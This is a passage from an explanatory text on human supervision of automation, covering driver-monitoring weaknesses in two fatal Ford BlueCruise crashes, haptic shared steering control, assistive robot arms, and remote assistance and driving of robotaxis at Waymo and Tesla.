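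The 28 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often drivers would crash on public roads, because drivers may have been more willing to wait on a test track than in traffic, and hitting a garbage bag is less alarming than hitting a car. The main difficulty remains, though, because some drivers still lacked the knowledge they needed at that moment, even after being told the car's limits and with a steady view of the obstacle.

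### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles at night. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

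BlueCruise uses a camera on the steering column to estimate where the driver is looking. The crash cars issued an alert when the driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. If the driver was looking at the instrument panel, a visual message appeared first, and a chime followed three seconds later if their eyes had not returned to the road. If the driver was looking elsewhere, the message and chime came together. If the driver still did not look back at the road, the car added more urgent sounds and vibration, and eventually braked.

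The timer's weakness was that a 0.2-second glance at the road normally restarted the five-second count. In principle, a driver could look at a screen for 4.8 seconds, look up for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, spending 96 per cent of the time looking away. At 72 mph, the car would travel about 155 metres during each look at the screen.

In San Antonio, the driver was following directions to a charging station at about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone. The road was lit, and the stopped Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds. The car warned the driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. The driver spent four of the last five seconds looking at the central screen, in three glances of 1.0 to 1.6 seconds, and looked back at the road after each one for 0.4 seconds or less.

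The monitoring system classified this driver as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence. According to the NTSB, the driver looked away for a total of 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. But the long glance that triggered the first alert must have begun at least 34 seconds before impact, so the total covers slightly more than 30 seconds.

Eight days later, in Philadelphia, the driver's eyes pointed towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. But an image from the driver-facing camera showed the driver holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators recreated the position in another Mach-E and asked a person to look at a phone held there. The system recorded the person as looking through the windscreen, because the camera could not see the phone.

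Alcohol was involved in both crashes. The NTSB estimates that the Philadelphia driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08, and says that cannabis may have worsened the impairment. In San Antonio, police saw no signs of intoxication in the Ford driver, but the Honda driver probably had a level above 0.3, which may explain why the Honda was stopped in the lane.

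### What speed did to the time available

The Philadelphia car was travelling at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. At that speed, the road allowed a clear view of the stopped cars for about five seconds, compared with nearly eight at the limit. With the hard braking assumed above, the driver would have had to start braking within three seconds of seeing them, or within about six and a half seconds at 45 mph. Another car swerved out of the way shortly before the crash, so the driver's actual view may have been shorter.

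Ford offered a version of cruise control that could adjust to the posted speed limit, but BlueCruise did not require drivers to use it. Drivers could set this feature to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The NTSB infers that the Philadelphia driver was not using it, because the car was going 27 mph over the limit. Even with the feature on, the driver could have gone through the roadworks at 65 mph.

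Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because the sensors could mistake a sign or bridge for a stopped car and make the car brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit. Ford told investigators that it would not expect the separate automatic emergency braking system to recognise a stationary car reliably in such conditions.

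So if a driver at 72 mph saw a stopped car and waited for the cruise control to respond, it would not have responded. The driver could not have learned this from an icon showing that BlueCruise was active, and earlier experience could be misleading, since the same car might slow for stopped traffic at lower speeds. The San Antonio driver had bought the car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles.

### The recommendations and Ford's reply

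The NTSB found that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. It also criticised Ford's monitoring and speed settings and the lack of federal standards for Level 2 systems. It recommended that the road safety regulator, NHTSA, require monitoring that counts repeated short glances and distinguishes looking at a phone from looking at the road. It also asked for alerts timed to minimise how long drivers look away from the road.

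The NTSB asked Ford to make the same improvements in new cars, to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to set more suitable speed margins. Drivers could switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, although neither driver in these crashes had done so. The NTSB also repeated its call for all new vehicles to have technology that detects alcohol impairment.

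Ford's spokesperson said the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to ArcaMax. This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because a system can work as intended and still be poorly designed. The journalist Shepardson reports that Ford also pointed to alcohol in one of the crashes and promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration". NHTSA said it had three pending investigations of BlueCruise.

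CBT News reports that, according to the NTSB, the crashes would have happened even with an updated version of BlueCruise. The recommended changes could still help, because the NTSB found that if the Philadelphia car had been traveling at 45 mph, its warning and emergency braking systems would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

Ford has since announced a second generation of BlueCruise. Levin's *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* describes a system that will handle motorway interchanges and merges from entry to exit, still under the driver's supervision. If it handles more situations without help, drivers will have fewer reminders that they may need to intervene.

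Dnistran, in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, reports that people have already driven 1 billion miles hands-free with the existing system. But nobody can calculate a reliable crash rate from that distance, because the count of crashes is probably incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from the driver's post on an internet forum two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash when the NTSB called a month after it happened.

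### What driver monitoring can and cannot tell

A driver monitoring system is also an interface, because its alerts affect what drivers think supervision requires. If a quick glance always stops the alert, drivers may come to think a quick glance is enough. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sets stricter requirements for its top ratings than Ford's system met.

| | Ford's system in the crash cars | Euro NCAP's requirements |
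|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Did not add them up | Detect a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | Usually 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds for repeated short looks |
| Phone held high on the steering wheel | Could not detect it | Must detect it |

None of the San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road would have reset Euro NCAP's count of short looks away. A stricter system might therefore have warned the driver again. It is less certain that the driver would have seen the Honda and braked in time, since an alert eight seconds before the crash had not kept the driver's attention on the road for long.

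Other ways of monitoring drivers have different limitations. A sensor in the steering column can detect force on the wheel, but a driver can rest a hand on it while watching a film. Heart rate and skin measurements can reveal stress or sleepiness, but a relaxed driver may be rightly confident or unaware of the danger. Ford's camera system was not designed to detect drowsiness or impairment, and Ford's separate drowsiness feature worked only while the driver was steering.

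Better cameras could have addressed the problems of the hidden phone in Philadelphia and the brief glances in San Antonio, but not the one that Victor and colleagues found. A driver who is looking at a stationary car and expects the automation to brake has the same gaze as one who is about to brake, so a camera cannot tell them apart until one of them acts.

A car could look for that difference by checking whether the driver starts to brake when a hazard appears, but only if the car has detected the hazard itself, and then it could sound a warning or brake on its own. If the car misses the hazard, it has no way to detect that the driver's calm is a mistake.

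## Controls shared by person and machine

In shared control, the person and the machine act on the same controls at the same time, whereas in traded control they take turns, as when a driver responds to a takeover request. A wheel or pedal can register the driver's first push, while camera images of a driver looking at a stopped car don't show whether the driver is about to brake. If a motor applies the machine's correction to the same wheel or pedal, the driver can feel what the machine is doing.

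### Feeling the car's plan through the wheel

In *Haptic shared control*, Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) argue for sharing control through touch. The driver and a motor both apply force to the steering wheel, and the wheel's position still directs the car. If the car drifts towards the left edge of its lane, the computer calculates the steering angle that would bring it back, and the motor pulls the wheel towards that angle like a spring. The driver can let the wheel turn if they agree, or hold it in place if they are steering around a pothole.

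The pull on the steering wheel shows which way the automation is set to steer, and the driver can feel it without looking at the dashboard. The driver can also intervene quickly by pushing back, because their hands are already on the wheel. But the driver can't tell from the pull why the automation is steering that way. A tug to the right could be a return to the lane centre or the start of a swerve around something the driver has not seen.

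The stiffness of this imaginary spring determines how much authority the automation has. A weak spring is easy to override but gives little help. A stiff one keeps the car closer to its planned path, but if the driver cannot overpower it, the car is in effect steering itself. Abbink and colleagues therefore want the forces to stay below what a driver can produce. They found that designers seemed to set the stiffness mostly by trial and error.

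In an experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie, a steering wheel that guided drivers along a planned path improved lane following by at least 30 per cent and reduced the demand on drivers' eyes by about 29 per cent. But when drivers had to leave the path to avoid objects, they worked harder and hit more objects than drivers without guidance, because the wheel kept pulling them back.

Later designs reduced this conflict. In one, the computer switched its target to the next lane when the driver pushed firmly enough and the surroundings allowed it. This felt like pushing the car over a small hill, and using the indicator made the hill less steep. When an obstacle was straight ahead, another design made the wheel less stiff around the angle that led into it, or even pushed the wheel away from that angle. The driver chose which side to pass on, and the motor then helped. In a simulator, drivers with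 this support crashed less often and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner than drivers without it.

### The horse-and-rider model

*The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003) compares sharing control with a machine to riding a horse. A cyclist hurrying through a crowded park has to stop to read a map, but a horse rider can read it while moving, because the horse avoids trees and people by itself and the rider can feel what it is doing through the seat and reins.

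Flemisch and colleagues imagine a vehicle with a motorised joystick that works like a horse's reins. A rider on a loose rein stays in contact while the horse chooses its path, and can tighten the rein to direct it more closely. Similarly, the operator could take more control by gripping the joystick firmly. If the vehicle detected danger or could not choose a route, it would become more cautious, and the operator would feel where it was trying to go. Without any direction from the operator, it would stop or stay out of danger.

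Goodrich and colleagues later built two such modes into a flight simulator, as Abbink and colleagues describe. In loose-rein mode, the control was stiff around the angle the automation selected. A firm, sustained input from the pilot switched it to tight-rein mode, which was softer.

The model gives a good explanation of why a supervisor might stay in physical contact with a machine that does most of the work. It is less helpful for judging what the machine can do. A horse avoids a tree by instinct, but the cruise control in the BlueCruise crashes was not designed to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph. Flemisch and colleagues acknowledge that horses are imperfect and that riding takes substantial training, which most drivers would not get for a new car.

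### How authority settles a disagreement

Many systems combine the two sets of commands in software, using a weighted average:

executed command = (1 − a) × person's command + a × machine's command

Here, a is the machine's authority, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose the person commands −10, a turn to the left, and the machine commands +10, a turn to the right.

| Machine's authority, a | Executed command | What happens |
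|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −4 | The machine turns left, though less than the person asked |
| 0.5 | 0 | The commands cancel out |
| 0.7 | +4 | The machine turns right |

The person makes the same correction each time, but it succeeds only in the first case. Someone who does not know the value of *a* cannot predict the result, and may think the control is broken in the third case.

*Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (2020) describes how drivers gain authority over a shared steering wheel by tensing their muscles. In a simplified version that ignores the forces from the road, the driver's arms and the motor are two springs pulling the wheel towards different angles. The wheel's position depends on *a*, the motor's share of the total stiffness. If the motor aims right and the driver aims equally far left, a motor stiffness of 7 and an arm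 stiffness of 3 make *a* 0.7, and the wheel turns right. If the driver tenses to a stiffness of 7, *a* falls to 0.5 and the wheel stays straight. If the driver tenses further, the wheel turns left.

Blending the two inputs in software can remove this physical contest. *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) describes an arrangement in which only the driver turns the steering wheel, and the computer alters the command before it reaches the road wheels. The driver could then be turning the wheel left while the car goes right. Abbink and colleagues, discussing a similar way of mixing inputs in aircraft, warn that people will find it hard to know when and how to disagree with the automation because they cannot tell what it is adding. The vehicle's response to the same input also changes over time, which could weaken the person's sense of how it handles.

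A computer can also reduce its own authority when the driver resists. The controller in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020) yields once the driver's command is firm enough. The tests used a simulated driver, but a real driver might tense up from fright without choosing a direction, and a controller that responds only to firmness would yield to that too.

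Giving the person more authority also lets through more of the person's mistakes. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, debate this using Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulator experiment on emergency steering. De Winter assumes that the automation steers correctly in 99 per cent of emergencies and towards a collision in the rest. From this assumption and the simulator results, de Winter calculates that 1,000 emergencies would lead to 10 collisions if the automation steered alone, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance.

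The simulated automation also steered wrongly in some trials, and drivers who could not overrule it then crashed more often than those who shared the wheel. But de Winter calculates that automation alone would still cause fewer crashes than haptic shared control if it steered towards a collision in 25 per cent of emergencies. The calculation applies to a swerve that leaves the driver almost no time to judge, so it is weak evidence about ordinary supervision, where a driver may have several seconds to notice a bad plan.

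### Motion that shows which goal the robot has inferred

Sharing control is harder when the machine first has to guess what the person is trying to do. *Legible Shared Autonomy*, from June 2026, studies robot arms for people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick, and the robot infers which object they want and helps them reach it. If a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, an efficient movement towards the tissue looks like a movement towards the cup. Users may then keep steering when they could have let go, or notice a wrong guess only when the arm has gone well off course.

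The researchers adapted legible motion to show the robot's guess about the user's goal. At each moment, the robot favours movements that make progress and that are much more likely to come from a user heading for the inferred goal than from one heading for the goal most easily confused with it. A setting, λ, determines how much this clarity counts. At zero, the robot considers only progress.

The robot's authority depends on its confidence and on its distance from the inferred goal. With the settings used in the simulation, the rule is:

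a = 0.4 + 0.4 × c × n

The confidence factor, c, rises from 0 when the robot is 60 per cent sure of the goal to 1 when it is certain. The nearness factor, n, rises from 0 at 800 pixels from the goal to 1 at 100 pixels. If the robot is 80 per cent sure and 450 pixels away, both factors are 0.5, so a is 0.5.

If the user commands −10 and the robot commands +10, the result is −2 at the robot's lowest authority, slightly in the user's favour, and +6 at its highest authority, 0.8. The paper describes the lowest setting as preserving full user control, but the robot still has a 40 per cent share. Letting go of the joystick does not stop the arm, because the robot then takes over completely.

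In the simulation, 20 people used a game controller to steer a dot towards one of two targets that were close together. Each person did five trials at each of three levels of legibility. The program paused halfway through each trial to ask participants whether the robot had understood their intention and which goal it had inferred. Participants rated the robot after one more trial at each level.

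| Measure | No added legibility | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which people thought the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Trials in which people correctly named its inferred goal | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Rated intuitiveness (1–10) | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Rated collaboration (1–10) | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

Without added legibility, people did little better than chance at naming the robot's goal. The medium legibility setting produced almost all of the improvement, and some participants found the high setting too assertive. Legible motion also reduced people's steering effort by 47 per cent.

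Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart, five times with legible motion and five times without. With legible motion, ratings of intuitiveness rose from 5.08 to 8.25 and steering effort fell by 27 per cent, but the average reach took 11.13 seconds instead of 9.91. The researchers did not pause the arm to ask questions, partly for safety, so only the simulation provides direct evidence that people understood the robot's guess better.

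Neither study directly tested what happens when the robot is confident about the wrong goal. Legible motion should help the user spot the mistake sooner. But the authority rule would also give the robot its largest share of control as it approached the wrong box, and at a share of 0.8, the user could push the joystick fully the other way without reversing the arm. The user's input also feeds into the robot's guess, so continued resistance might lower its confidence and return some authority to the user. The speed of that correction would matter a great deal if the wrong object were dangerous, such as a cup of hot tea.

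### Assistance that yields or switches off

Steering assistance in cars on the road handles conflicting input from the driver more simply. When a driver steers within the lane, for instance to leave more room beside a lorry, some systems let the driver steer and then resume centring the car, while others switch off.

Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 US owners of cars with partial automation between August 2023 and March 2024. At that time, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stayed on while the driver steered, but Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stopped centring the car. Tesla drivers then had to reactivate the system, according to *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which ran the survey.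 Super Cruise could resume by itself, but only after the driver had returned to the centre of the lane and stopped steering, and sometimes after a delay.

The argument for switching off is that it avoids mode confusion, since a driver who has taken the wheel and believes the assistance is off will not be surprised by a sudden steering correction. But this works only if drivers know that steering switches the assistance off. Mueller and colleagues showed owners a video of a car moving gently from one side of its lane to the other and asked how their own system would respond. In all four groups, most thought it would stay on. A Tesla or GM driver with this belief could edge away from a lorry and then expect the car to steer itself around the next bend.

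The survey also suggests that drivers are less likely to intervene if doing so switches the system off. Owners watched videos of a car like theirs passing a pickup truck that was towing a trailer. When the trailer had been weaving, about 10 per cent of Tesla and GM owners said they would keep both hands off the wheel, compared with about 5 per cent of Ford and Nissan owners. After the researchers adjusted for how often people normally drove hands-free, Ford and Nissan owners were 48 per cent less likely to say this. They were also 29 per cent more likely to say they would steer to one side. On an empty road, the two groups hardly differed in whether they would keep their hands on the wheel.

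According to Mueller, a plausible reason is that drivers get tired of reactivating a system every time they steer. This could be true despite the owners' mistaken beliefs, since people can learn that steering is a nuisance without knowing exactly what the system does. But the owners were only stating their intentions, and people who like to steer may have chosen different cars. IIHS nevertheless favours systems that yield to the driver. Its safety ratings require lane centring to stay on when the driver adjusts the steering, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024).

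Automation that stays on while the driver steers should not resist so strongly that drivers feel they are fighting the wheel. Some carmakers begin with high resistance and reduce it rapidly as the driver keeps turning. Petermeijer describes a test-track comparison in which a car's planned path went very close to a parked car. Drivers preferred the version of the system that stayed on while they corrected the path, even though they felt the wheel push back, to the version that switched off when they made a correction.

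Yielding can also cause mode confusion. De Winter points out that when the driver is already following the planned path, the guiding force may be too weak to feel, so the wheel could feel the same whether the system is on or off. The driver still needs a light or another signal to show which it is.

### When the support disappears

People who get used to guidance may steer badly when it stops. In a driving simulator, 32 people drove at a fixed 100 kilometres an hour with different kinds of haptic support, which shut down without warning just before a bend. With strong continuous guidance, drivers' largest deviation from the lane centre averaged 0.27 metres in a similar earlier bend and 0.68 metres after the shutdown. The average was 0.46 metres for people who had been driving without support. With guidance half as strong, it was 0.56 metres after the shutdown, which was not significantly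 worse than driving without support. The effect of losing strong guidance faded quickly.

Guidance that acted only when the car was about to stray more than half a metre from the centre caused no clear after-effect. Drivers had been steering themselves almost all the time, so they had little to readjust to. But most of them could not tell when this support had failed, whereas drivers with continuous guidance usually felt it disappear. Designers therefore have to choose between support that drivers depend on less and support whose failure they can feel.

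Shared control did better than automated steering in a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, which de Winter and colleagues discuss. When the automation failed without warning just before a curve, drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane, but all those who had left the steering to the automation ran off the road. De Winter objects that a complete failure at such a bad moment is rare. Petermeijer proposes a compromise, with traded control where the road is simple and the car can give plenty of warning, and shared control where the automation's limits are harder to predict.

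Guidance can also make people drive faster while it is working. In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, de Winter and colleagues tested 24 people on a narrow, curving lane in a simulator. The drivers averaged 113.3 kilometres an hour with continuous guidance and 105.7 without it. A version that faded out between 125 and 130 kilometres an hour prevented this increase.

These experiments lasted minutes or hours, and Abbink and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied long-term reliance or loss of skill. Some evidence from Volvo's Pilot Assist, which de Winter classes as haptic shared control, is discouraging. Drivers must hold the wheel to feel what it is doing, but IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month with the system, drivers were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when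 they drove manually.

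## Supervising robots and vehicles from a distance

A remote operator relies on cameras, microphones and a data link, and cannot feel what the automation is doing as a driver can when sharing a steering wheel with a motor. Companies accept this limitation because a robot that works alone most of the time needs a person only occasionally, so one operator can look after several. But when a robot needs help, the operator may have only seconds to understand a machine they were not watching.

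### What the data link leaves out

A remote operator loses side vision, a good sense of depth and the feel of movement. A driver in the vehicle feels the bump through the seat when a front wheel touches a kerb, but on a screen a grass bank can look almost level. A driver may also hear a siren before the fire engine comes into view, while an operator without live audio cannot.

Latency, the time information takes to travel between the vehicle and the operator, is a further problem. The operator sees the scene late and the command reaches the vehicle late, so the two delays add up. Waymo gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Even if the operator reacts instantly, a car with a latency of 150 milliseconds each way moves 1.3 metres at 10 mph, or 4.7 metres at 35 mph, between capturing an image and receiving a command based on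 it. With 250 milliseconds each way, the distances are 2.2 and 7.8 metres.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American companies, cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance, in which the vehicle keeps driving itself. The companies that gave average one-way latencies reported figures from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to reach the operator and 80 to get back to the car.

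A console can replace some of what the operator has lost.

| What the operator lacks | What a console can add | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Side vision | Camera views in several directions | Anything hidden from every camera |
| Depth | A three-dimensional map built from the sensors | Objects the sensors missed |
| Feel of movement | Speed, tilt and wheel angle | The instant warning that a bump gives |
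| Sound | Live audio | Sounds the microphones did not pick up |
| The vehicle's present position | A predicted path, showing where it will be when a command arrives | Sudden movements by other people |
| What happened before the call | Recorded video | Time to watch it |

According to TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, Waymo's operators get live and recorded camera views and a three-dimensional map of what the sensors detect. Zoox, another robotaxi company, also shows its operators what the car intends to do, so they can compare the plan with the scene before the car moves.

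If one person supervises several machines, the console also needs a queue of requests, sorted by urgency rather than order of arrival. A robot blocking the exit of a fire station should come before one waiting in an empty car park, even if its request arrived later.

### How many robots one person can manage

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, roughly how long it can work well without attention. The interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. These two times determine the fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage.

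Suppose a robot can work safely for 120 seconds without attention and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time. Each robot occupies the operator for 30 seconds in every 150, or a fifth of the time, so five robots fill the operator's time completely. If NT is the neglect time and IT the interaction time, the general rule is:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

The added 1 counts the robot the operator is attending to while the others run by themselves. If a better console cuts the interaction time to 20 seconds, the same operator can manage 120 / 20 + 1 = 7 robots. To reach seven without improving the console, engineers would have to raise the neglect time from 120 to 180 seconds.

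Interaction time is hard to measure because nobody can see how long an operator spends thinking about a robot. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure the fan-out and how long robots stay active, then use their equation to calculate the interaction effort.

The simple rule assumes that robots need help one after another and that the operator understands each one immediately. Missy Cummings and colleagues extended it to include waiting time. A robot may wait in a queue while the operator helps another (WQ), and then wait again while the operator regains situation awareness (WS):

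fan-out = NT / (IT + WQ + WS) + 1

With a neglect time of 120 seconds, the number falls quickly:

| Delays included | Interaction takes 30 s | Interaction takes 20 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7 |
| 10 s of re-orientation | 4 | 5 |
| 10 s of re-orientation and 20 s in the queue | 3 | 3.4, so 3 |

In the last row, the faster console no longer allows an extra robot. In practice, the faster console would probably also shorten the queue, since the operator would finish with each robot sooner. This is a weakness of the formula, because the queue depends on the number of robots, which the formula is supposed to predict.

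*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reached a more generous estimate, finding that the maximum team size was always at least as large as the simple fan-out. In its simulations of robots surveying an area, the robots covered ground much faster when another scheduling rule replaced first-come, first-served. The estimates may differ partly because an extra survey robot can do useful work even if it sometimes has to wait, whereas a car waiting in a traffic lane blocks other people.

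Estimates from practice range from two or three people per robot to one person for 12 to 16 robots. Crandall and Cummings (2007) doubt that any single measure can describe such different teams. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) introduced a model in *Fan-Out Revisited* that they found more accurate than the usual models based on neglect time.

### Explaining a plan to someone who was looking elsewhere

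How long a supervisor takes to re-orient depends partly on how well the console explains the robot's situation. Designers can organise that explanation using the three levels of Chen and colleagues' transparency model. Suppose a delivery robot has stopped on a pavement and proposes another route. At the first level, the console shows that the robot has stopped and plans to cross the road. At the second, it adds that scaffolding blocks the pavement and that the next crossing avoids a flight of steps. At the third, it predicts that the parcel will arrive four minutes late and marks the height of the far kerb as uncertain.

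An operator who sees only the first level can approve the plan but has little basis for judging it. An operator who also sees the second level can reject the detour if the camera shows that the scaffolding leaves a gap. The third level directs the operator's attention to the kerb before the robot reaches it.

Mercado and colleagues (2016) studied how people managing a team of simulated unmanned vehicles chose between a planning system's preferred plan and its backup, which was sometimes better. When the display included reasons and predictions, participants more often accepted the preferred plan when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Their response time and workload did not increase.

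The improvement in both scores matters because a display that only made people trust the system more could lead them to accept more bad plans as well as more good ones. For example, if a planning system is right in 16 cases out of 20, an operator who accepts every plan makes the right choice 80 per cent of the time but catches none of the four bad plans.

The later robotic mule experiment cannot show that such displays improve decisions, because participants could not reject the mule's plans. The extra information can also slow people down, as it did in Helldin and colleagues' test with a target classifier.

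Even a small delay reduces the number of robots an operator can manage. If reading an explanation adds five seconds to a 30-second interaction, the simple fan-out falls from 5 to 4.4, so the operator can manage one fewer robot. The explanation is still worthwhile if it saves more than five seconds of searching through camera views or prevents a serious mistake. Model reconciliation could shorten the explanation by showing only the facts the operator needs to understand the plan.

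### Advising a robotaxi and driving it

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff help automated vehicles. Aurora (2026) replied that its driverless trucks request help when they need it and that staff can only give information or advice. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility replied that its operators suggest or approve driving choices but have no access to the steering or brakes.

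Waymo and Tesla give their operators different powers, according to their letters to the senator:

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the contact | The car's driving system | The driving system or a rider |
| How a request reaches an operator | Software matches it with someone certified for that task | Software assigns it from a queue |
| What the operator may normally do | Answer questions and suggest a path | Give advice, change the path or destination, nudge the car a short distance, lock or unlock doors and reboot systems |
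| Whether the operator may drive | No, apart from a tool that moves a stopped car at 2 mph at fixed steering angles | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| One-way delay | About 150 ms in the US and 250 ms abroad | Not disclosed |

In its February letter, Waymo wrote that it had used the 2 mph tool only in training. The tool is meant to move a stopped car from a lane on a fast road onto the shoulder. Tesla's direct control also starts from a standstill, and the software checks the connection and the car's condition before accepting commands. The link carries video, audio and measurements from the car, but the letter does not describe the operator's screen.

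Waymo's operators answer requests from cars, usually within seconds, and then return to a pool to wait for the next one, rather than continuously watching a car or group of cars. Nobody has to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, and a small team can serve a large fleet. But the operators supervise only in a limited sense, because nobody expects them to notice trouble before the car does. If a car misreads a scene without registering any uncertainty, it may never send a request, and a better display on the operator's console wouldn't fix that.

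A request also does not always mean that the car needs a person. According to Waymo's letter, its cars may request more context even when they can proceed confidently, and the cars resolve the vast majority of questions before anyone answers. This is a fair reason not to treat every request as a failure, but a weaker one for withholding the number of requests, as all seven companies did. Without that number, outsiders cannot work out how long the cars can safely go without help.

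Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 operators on duty for some 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. If requests took 30 seconds on average, one from each car about every 21 minutes would keep the operators fully occupied. The real limit is probably different, since some cars will be parked and some operators handle only certain tasks.

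### When the operator makes the mistake

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, according to NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, but an operator in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

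In this case the car had stopped correctly, and the operator's answer made it drive on. The companies had assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. A car can check that kind of advice against its own sensors, but an answer is much harder to check when the car sent the question because it was unsure.

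In the report, the senator asks whether the operator had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The operator's location rules out overseas staffing as the explanation, but the NTSB has not yet determined the cause. A designer could still reduce the risk of such errors by having the console show a short clip beside the question, because flashing lights may be dark in a single frame. The console could also require a second opinion before a "no" lets the car proceed, because a mistaken "no" could have injured a child, while the opposite error would only have kept the car waiting.

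A remote operator who drives the vehicle can cause a crash more directly. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three such crashes from Tesla's reports to the US road safety agency. In July 2025, a safety monitor in an Austin car asked for help because the car would not move forward. The remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that neither car had passengers.

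The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026. A Tesla had stopped on a dead-end street. While a remote operator was helping it leave, the car went onto a grassy slope and struck a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, causing only property damage. Someone standing beside the car might have seen the stump, though Tesla's report does not establish what the operator could see on the screen.

All three speeds were within Tesla's 10 mph limit. At 8 mph, a car travels about 4.6 metres, roughly a car's length, if the operator takes one second to react and the link adds 0.3 seconds. That is a lot beside a kerb or a fence. A 2 mph limit would cut the distance to just over a metre.

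These reports cannot show how often remote driving goes wrong, because they include only interventions that ended in a crash and Tesla does not disclose how many ended safely. Operators take over when the car is already stuck, so their task may be harder than ordinary driving at the same speed.

The Houston report is also unclear about who was steering. Tesla listed the operator type as remote, but its description refers both to a driving system receiving remote support and to a "remote assistance operator" recovering the vehicle. IIHS has asked NHTSA to record remote driving and remote assistance separately, which would make such cases clearer. The distinction will matter more if Tesla removes its safety monitors. *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August that the company might already have done so in Austin.

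### When many cars need help at once

Fan-out is an average, so it works as a guide to staffing only if requests are spread out over time. Suppose ten operators each handle two requests a minute, so the team can answer 20 a minute, and on a normal day it receives 15. If traffic lights fail across a district and the rate rises to 30, the backlog grows by ten a minute, and after 12 minutes 120 cars are waiting. The next car to send a request will wait six minutes. Even if the rate then drops back to 15, the team needs another 24 minutes to clear the queue.

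On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment. They had worked during smaller power cuts, but this time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions and their requests created a backlog.

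Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account. The first traffic lights failed around noon, but for several hours the cars had no notable difficulty. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

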